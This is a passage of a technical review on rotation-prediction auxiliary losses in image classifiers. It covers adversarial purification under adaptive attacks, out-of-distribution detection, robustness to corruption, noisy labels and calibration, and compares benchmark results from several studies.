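Every attack except the last appears to target only the classifier, the weakness that the 2022 study criticized. AutoAttack again looks weaker than PGD. Returned clean photographs can't be the main reason here, because the unprotected network has almost no robustness. More likely, AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the classifier, and the repair can easily undo a perturbation that only just succeeded.

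REAL also does better under C&W and DeepFool than on clean images, which shouldn't happen if the attacks work. One probable contributor is a rule that lets REAL stop as soon as the self-supervised loss is low and the predicted class has changed. A changed answer may well be right when an attack has fooled the classifier, but any change is a mistake when a clean image was already classified correctly.

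The result in the last row partly addresses the 2022 criticism. Ma and colleagues reran the attack that had broken SOAP, with the same settings and 1,000 steps, and REAL kept 18.70% accuracy. On a Wide ResNet 28-10, it raised accuracy from 11.30% to 20.50%. REAL improves on SOAP under that attack, but its accuracy is far below the 48.97% they list for TRADES under AutoAttack. TRADES also needs no repair at test time, whereas REAL increases SOAP's time per image from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds.

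Even 18.70% may be too high. The same 1,000-step attack left the undefended Wide ResNet with 17.20% accuracy, although 20 steps of ordinary PGD had reduced it to zero, so the attack wasn't working properly. Its settings were also designed for SOAP, not for REAL's entropy stages and stopping rules. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain partly to these stages making the gradient direction harder for the attacker to find, which would weaken the attack without necessarily making the classifier more robust. They also tried an attack that includes the self-supervised loss and the entropy in its objective, but the same kind of test had made SOAP look safe.

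### Repair with a separate model

Later work on purification largely accepts the 2022 result. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* cites it for the finding that performance drops sharply when attackers take the defence into account. *ZeroPur* (2024) reports that its method, which needs no extra training, remains less effective against strong adaptive attacks.

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent accuracy under attack. It uses a separate generative model, trained to remove noise from images, that no longer shares layers with the classifier. The method searches near each input for an image that this model can reconstruct well after noise is added. It fixes all its random choices in advance, and the attacker knows them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.68% on clean images, 84.17% under a 20-step attack that ignored the repair, and 69.08%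 under one that took the repair into account.

PurSAMERE's 69.08% is much better than SOAP's result, and this time the attack includes the repair. But the attack roughly approximates the repair by assuming that it passes changes in the input through unchanged. Croce and colleagues warn that this approximation can be weak when a repair takes many steps, and PurSAMERE takes 232. The 69.08% is therefore an upper limit that a better attack might lower. It is also below the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench, which classifies each image in a single pass.

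## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and coping with corrupted data

SOAP tries to repair a new image by lowering its self-supervised loss. The same loss can also help flag images unlike those in the training set, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in 2019, and they also tested rotation prediction on blurred or noisy photographs and on training sets with wrong labels. The "uncertainty" in their title refers to out-of-distribution detection. They did not measure calibration, which is whether a network that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. None of these networks had adversarial training.

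Rotation prediction helped in all three experiments. Later benchmarks confirmed that it improves detection of outliers very different from the training images, but for outliers similar to the training images, the gain mostly disappeared once the classifier had more than ten classes.

### An anomaly score from two heads

A classifier usually gives its top class a higher probability on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), therefore flags an image when that probability is low. Hendrycks and colleagues added a rotation head and trained on CIFAR-10 with the loss

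$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \sum_{r} -\log p_{\text{rot}}\left(r \mid R_r(x)\right)$$

As printed, each rotation counts eight times as much as in their adversarial experiments, where they averaged the four losses and halved the result. At test time, the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} -\log p_{\text{rot}}\left(r \mid R_r(x)\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

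The second term measures how far the class probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$. It is zero when every class gets the same probability and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of it, which would make confident predictions look anomalous, so this is probably a slip.)

Suppose the class head gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the nine other classes. The KL term is then 1.85. If the rotation head gives the correct angles probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the average rotation loss is 0.16 and the score is −1.69. Suppose a picture of a house number gets 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for each other class. The KL term is the same, so it doesn't distinguish the two images. But if the rotation head gives the correct angles probabilities of only 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the rotation loss is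 1.06 and the score rises to −0.79, so the detector ranks the house number as more anomalous.

This detector differs from the baseline in both its training and its score. A gain could come entirely from the rotation head, even if the classifier's features had not improved. Applying MSP to the network trained with rotation prediction would test the features, but the paper doesn't report that result.

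### Textures and house numbers against similar objects

The table gives averages over five runs. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray experiments, here measures how well a method ranks outliers as more anomalous than CIFAR-10 images (50% is chance). The false positive rate is the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers.

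| Outliers | AUROC, MSP → rotation (%) | False positives, MSP → rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3 → 99.0 | 8.1 → 1.2 |
| Random two-valued pixels | 97.5 → 99.1 | 5.9 → 1.1 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 94.6 → 98.9 | 13.3 → 2.3 |
| Textures | 87.9 → 97.4 | 45.4 → 8.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9 → 98.9 | 25.7 → 2.7 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.7 → 92.2 | 46.0 → 38.4 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.5 → 93.2 | 39.5 → 28.7 |
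| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 87.2 → 90.9 | 45.9 → 44.9 |
| Mean | 91.4 → 96.2 | 28.7 → 16.0 |

Among the five sets of real images, the gain is smallest on CIFAR-100. Its images are the outliers most similar to CIFAR-10, since they are also small photographs of single objects, though from classes that CIFAR-10 lacks. The false positive rate barely moved, so catching 95% of these outliers would still mean rejecting almost half of all normal images. The AUROC could rise anyway because it covers every threshold, including those that catch fewer outliers.

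The pattern makes sense if the score largely measures how hard it is to tell which way up an image is. Many textures look much the same at every angle, so the rotation head fails on them and the score rises. Scenes and objects usually have a clear top and bottom, and some of the cues the head learned on CIFAR-10 probably still work. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) later reported a result that fits this explanation. A rotation network trained on 30 ImageNet classes without labels had an AUROC of 89.9% on textures but only 52.6% on Places365 scenes, barely better than guessing.

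### Training on a single class

The abstract of the 2019 paper reports that self-supervision outperforms fully supervised methods at detecting difficult outliers that are close to the training distribution. That comparison comes from a separate experiment, in which each detector trains on one class and flags images of the others. With only one class, there is no classification loss to combine with the self-supervised loss. The results therefore show how well predicting transformations detects outliers by itself, and they aren't evidence about auxiliary losses.

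For CIFAR-10, the detector makes 36 versions of each image by combining four rotations with vertical and horizontal shifts of −8, 0 or 8 pixels. Three heads predict the rotation and the two shifts. The detector adds up the probabilities they assign to the correct answers across all 36 versions, so a perfect network would score 108. A lower total indicates an unfamiliar image. If the heads average 0.8 on a familiar image and 0.6 on an unfamiliar one, the totals are about 86 and 65.

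The supervised baseline uses Outlier Exposure, which trains it to separate the chosen class from a large collection of other photographs. These serve as examples of outliers, which the self-supervised detector doesn't need. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (%) | 30 ImageNet classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with Outlier Exposure | 87.3 | 56.1 |
| Rotation only | 83.3 | 65.3 |
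| Rotation and shifts | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| Rotation, shifts, resizing and self-attention | not reported | 85.7 |

On CIFAR-10, predicting rotation alone performed worse than the supervised baseline, but adding shift prediction raised performance above it. The advantage varied between classes. The self-supervised detector reached 96.5% for horses, compared with 87.9% for the baseline, but only 77.5% for airplanes, compared with 87.6%.

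The 29.6-point lead on ImageNet is harder to interpret. The baseline was close to chance, so its training outliers evidently didn't prepare it for the test. The best self-supervised network also had self-attention layers, which let it compare distant parts of an image. These layers alone added 16.3 points to rotation prediction, and the paper doesn't report a supervised baseline that has them. On CIFAR-10, combining transformation prediction with Outlier Exposure reached 95.6%, better than either method alone, so a user who has suitable outlier images can use both.

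### Blur, noise and other corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues also took the ten-class classifier trained with an auxiliary rotation loss and tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The classifier was not trained on any of these corruptions.

Adding rotation prediction raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 72.3% to 76.9%, and accuracy on clean images from 94.7% to 95.5%. Gains reached 11.6 points for Gaussian noise and 11.4 for glass blur, and accuracy fell slightly only for JPEG compression. The rotation head isn't used to classify the images, so these results are better evidence than the detection results that rotation prediction improves the shared features. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. Kucer and colleagues later found that, under adversarial training, the effect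 on corrupted images depends on how the rotation loss is incorporated.

Accuracy on corrupted images fell to 63.7% when the classifier trained on images rotated by multiples of 90 degrees without predicting the angle, so rotated images alone don't explain the gain. As in Kucer and colleagues' experiments, some of the fall may be a general loss of accuracy rather than a particular weakness to corruption, but the paper doesn't report this network's accuracy on clean images.

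Moon, Kim and Heo (2022) argue in *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning* that an auxiliary task should teach rich features without changing the training images much. Their proposed task, localizable rotation, rotates only part of an image.

### Training on wrong labels

To test the effect of wrong labels, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced training labels at random. At corruption strength $s$, an image of class $i$ gets label $j$ with probability

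$$C_{ij} = (1-s)\,\mathbf{1}[i=j] + \frac{s}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $s = 0.6$, a dog keeps the label "dog" with probability 0.46 and gets each wrong label with probability 0.06. They averaged the test error over 11 strengths from 0 to 1.

They also combined rotation prediction with Gold Loss Correction (GLC), which uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate $C$ and then corrects the training loss. The table gives the average error without and with rotation prediction.

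| Correction | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 → 21.8 | 52.6 → 47.4 |
| GLC, 5% trusted labels | 14.6 → 10.5 | 48.3 → 43.2 |
| GLC, 10% trusted labels | 11.6 → 9.6 | 39.1 → 36.8 |

The averages understate the improvement without trusted labels because they include $s = 1$, where the labels carry no information and any network that relies on them has an expected error of 90% on CIFAR-10. This setting adds about 8.2 points to both averages. Over the other ten strengths, rotation prediction removed roughly 29% of the error.

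On CIFAR-10, adding rotation prediction to GLC with 5% trusted labels gave lower error than doubling the trusted labels to 10% (10.5% against 11.6%), but on CIFAR-100, doubling the trusted labels gave lower error (39.1% against 43.2%).

Rotation prediction may help because its labels are always correct, even when the class labels are not. But these networks first trained for 100 epochs on rotation alone, then for 40 epochs on the rotation and classification losses together, so the result combines the effects of pretraining and the auxiliary loss.

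As with robust overfitting, part of the gain might come from stopping at the right time, because the second stage of training is short. Networks tend to memorize wrong labels late in training, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that longer fine-tuning leads to overfitting to these labels. They chose the second stage's 40 epochs using clean labels, and they don't describe a baseline with equally short training on the class labels. With no wrong labels, the rotation networks had 1.3 points more error on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 more on CIFAR-100, which would be consistent with stopping early.

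### The detection gains in a shared benchmark

Researchers have often tested detectors on different outliers, and some tuned their detectors on the same outliers they used for testing. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules, with separate outliers for tuning. They ran each method three times on every training set except full ImageNet.

The benchmark separates near outliers from far ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives the AUROC in percent for MSP and for the 2019 rotation method, which again uses both heads for detection. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

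| Training set | Near, MSP → rotation | Far, MSP → rotation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 → 92.68 | 90.73 → 96.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 → 76.43 | 77.76 → 88.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 → 81.59 | 90.13 → 92.56 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.02 → 76.52 | 85.23 → 90.00 |

The CIFAR-10 gains are close to those from 2019. Rotation prediction had the highest near-outlier score on CIFAR-10 among methods that train without outliers, and the highest far-outlier score of all methods on CIFAR-100. But for near outliers it was worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and only half a point better on full ImageNet. If an outlier is an ordinary upright object, the rotation loss may be little help in telling whether its class is new, and adding that loss to the score could obscure the signal from the class head.

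One of the rotation method's results is better than in the original 2019 experiment. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) breaks down the scores on near outliers by dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the method lowered the false positive rate from 53.08% to 34.24%, whereas in 2019 the rate fell from 45.9% to 44.9%. The AUROCs in the two studies are nearly the same. The false positive rate depends on the hardest few outliers, so it can differ a lot between networks that rank most images equally well.

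Simpler methods are now competitive. LogitNorm, which keeps the logits at a fixed length during training and needs no second head, scored 92.33% on near outliers and 96.74% on far ones with CIFAR-10. On full ImageNet, ASH scored 78.17% on near outliers and 95.74% on far ones just by removing most of the activations in a late layer of an already trained network. When that network was trained with AugMix, a data augmentation method, ASH's near score rose to 82.16%. Outlier Exposure had the best near scores on both CIFAR datasets, but its training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets.

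The rotation method is also slow, because the network must process three extra copies of every image. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists it among detectors that can increase the computation needed for inference by orders of magnitude, although the copies alone should only multiply that computation by about four.

*BootOOD* (2025) reported lower CIFAR-10 scores for rotation prediction, at 86.62% for near outliers and 94.70% for far ones. This is weak evidence against the method, because the network classified only 80.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.35% in OpenOOD. The LogitNorm network in the same comparison classified only 59.56% correctly, so these networks were probably poorly trained. *RankOOD* (2025) still lists OpenOOD's scores for LogitNorm and Outlier Exposure.

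Detecting outliers and tolerating corruption can also conflict. A detector may flag a blurred photograph of a dog as unfamiliar, even though it still shows a dog. When the OpenOOD benchmark counted corrupted and restyled ImageNet photographs as normal, MSP's near-OOD score dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. A useful detector should ignore blur but flag new classes, so testing outlier detection and corruption robustness separately, as the 2019 study did, leaves out part of the problem.

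### Contrasting rotated copies

CSI (contrasting shifted instances) is a contrastive successor to the rotation detector. Like SimCLR, it pulls together copies of an image with different crops and colours, but it treats the four rotations of a photograph as different images and pushes them apart. A second loss trains the model to predict the angle. To score a new image, CSI compares its features with those of the nearest training image, factors in the length of its feature vector, and adds the output of the rotation head.

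On one-class CIFAR-10, CSI reached an AUROC of 94.3%. Tack and colleagues also reran the 2019 method of predicting rotations and shifts on the same ResNet-18, and it averaged 89.8% over five trials, close to the original 90.1%. The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the two ways of using rotation:

| Training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Contrastive training without rotation | 87.9 |
| Rotated copies pulled together | 76.5 |
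| Rotated copies pushed apart | 91.6 |
| Angle prediction alone | 88.6 |
| Copies pushed apart, with angle prediction | 94.3 |

Training the features to distinguish rotations improved detection, while training them to ignore rotation lowered it by 11.4 points. The rotated copies act as easily made outliers that resemble normal images. But when the normal images were textures, which have no natural upright position, using rotation this way made detection worse than plain contrastive training, and Gaussian noise worked better.

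Detection scores also depend on the test set. Tack and colleagues found that widely used resized copies of LSUN contained artefacts from the resizing. A network trained to predict rotations on unlabelled CIFAR-10 detected those copies with an AUROC of 89.2%, but its AUROC was only 77.7% when the images were resized properly.

CSI's version for labelled data scored less well in the shared benchmark. For near outliers, it reached 89.51% on CIFAR-10, three points below the older rotation method, and 71.45% on CIFAR-100, nearly nine points below MSP. However, its class accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 61.60%, compared with 77.25% for ordinary training, so the benchmark's training settings may not have suited it.

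### Calibration

The CSI paper reports calibration measurements for the labelled version of its method, while the 2019 study reports none. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a network is 95% confident on a group of images and right on 90% of them, that group's gap is 5 percentage points.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
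|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 6.44 |
| Supervised contrastive | 93.8 | 5.56 |
| CSI | 94.8 | 4.40 |
| CSI, averaged over four rotations | 96.1 | 3.50 |

The calibration error fell at every step, mostly because accuracy rose while confidence barely changed. If the networks were overconfident in every group, their average confidence is the sum of the two columns, which is 99.4% for ordinary training and 99.2% for CSI.

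These figures don't isolate the effect of an auxiliary rotation loss either. Labelled CSI treats each combination of class and angle as its own label. *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses an auxiliary rotation head, but its printed loss also trains the classifier on the rotated images, so the experiment combines rotation prediction with rotation augmentation.

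### Outliers that differ only in their class

A proof by Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, may explain the weak results on near outliers. It concerns a network that learns only a self-supervised task and keeps no more information than the task requires. If this information is statistically independent of the class, the network's features contain nothing about the class, so no detector that uses only those features can tell a new class from an old one.

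For example, the position of the eyes and mouth shows which way up a face is, regardless of its expression. A network could predict the rotation perfectly and still keep no information about whether the face is smiling or frowning.

To test this, they held out a quarter of the classes in a dataset as outliers, so that normal images and outliers looked as similar as possible. They trained the rotation network without class labels, and the detector measured the distance from an image's features to their nearest neighbours in the training set. The table gives the average AUROC over three random splits.

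| Data | MSP, trained with labels (%) | Rotation features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 70.8 | 46.1 |
| Car models | 69.2 | 51.1 |
| Dishes of food | 78.8 | 49.7 |

Rotation features did no better than guessing on any of the three datasets. This doesn't test the 2019 multi-class detector, which also has a class head and doesn't use distances. The class head can respond to a new facial expression even if the rotation head can't. But the result suggests that the rotation score helps only when the new class is harder to orient, which is more likely for a texture than for another kind of car.

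The theorem is strictest when the class and the task are independent, which is rare in photographs. Real networks may also keep more information than they need. Yang and colleagues found that contrastive features learned without labels detected held-out classes reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike.

### When an attacker perturbs the outliers

When a model has a detector, an attacker can also try to make an outlier look familiar or a normal image look anomalous. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) tests both attacks, separately and together, using PGD at 8/255. *ATOM* (2020) focuses on outliers and also combines adversarial perturbations with ordinary corruptions.

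Adversarial attacks can make undefended detectors rank most normal images as more anomalous than the outliers. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), several had a mean AUROC of about 5% to 15% under PGD, far below the 50% expected by chance. Defences helped but didn't solve the problem. For one detector on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 14.6% with adversarial training and 24.4% with the study's own defence.

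Those detectors did not use rotation prediction. The one from Hendrycks and colleagues does, but they tested it only on unattacked outliers, and an attack would probably defeat it too. Its anomaly score is differentiable with respect to every pixel, so an attacker can run PGD on the score, lowering the rotation loss while raising the class confidence. The detector's network also had only ordinary training, which gives no protection against PGD.

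Adversarial training is harder to add to detection than to classification because the training set contains no outliers to perturb. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) therefore generate outliers by editing normal images with a diffusion model. They argue that the outliers must be varied and close to the normal images. When they replaced Tiny ImageNet with house numbers, digits or noise as the source of outliers in two earlier robust detectors, performance dropped sharply, especially under attack. CSI uses rotated copies of the training images as near outliers, which might take less computation, but it doesn't train on adversarially perturbed copies.
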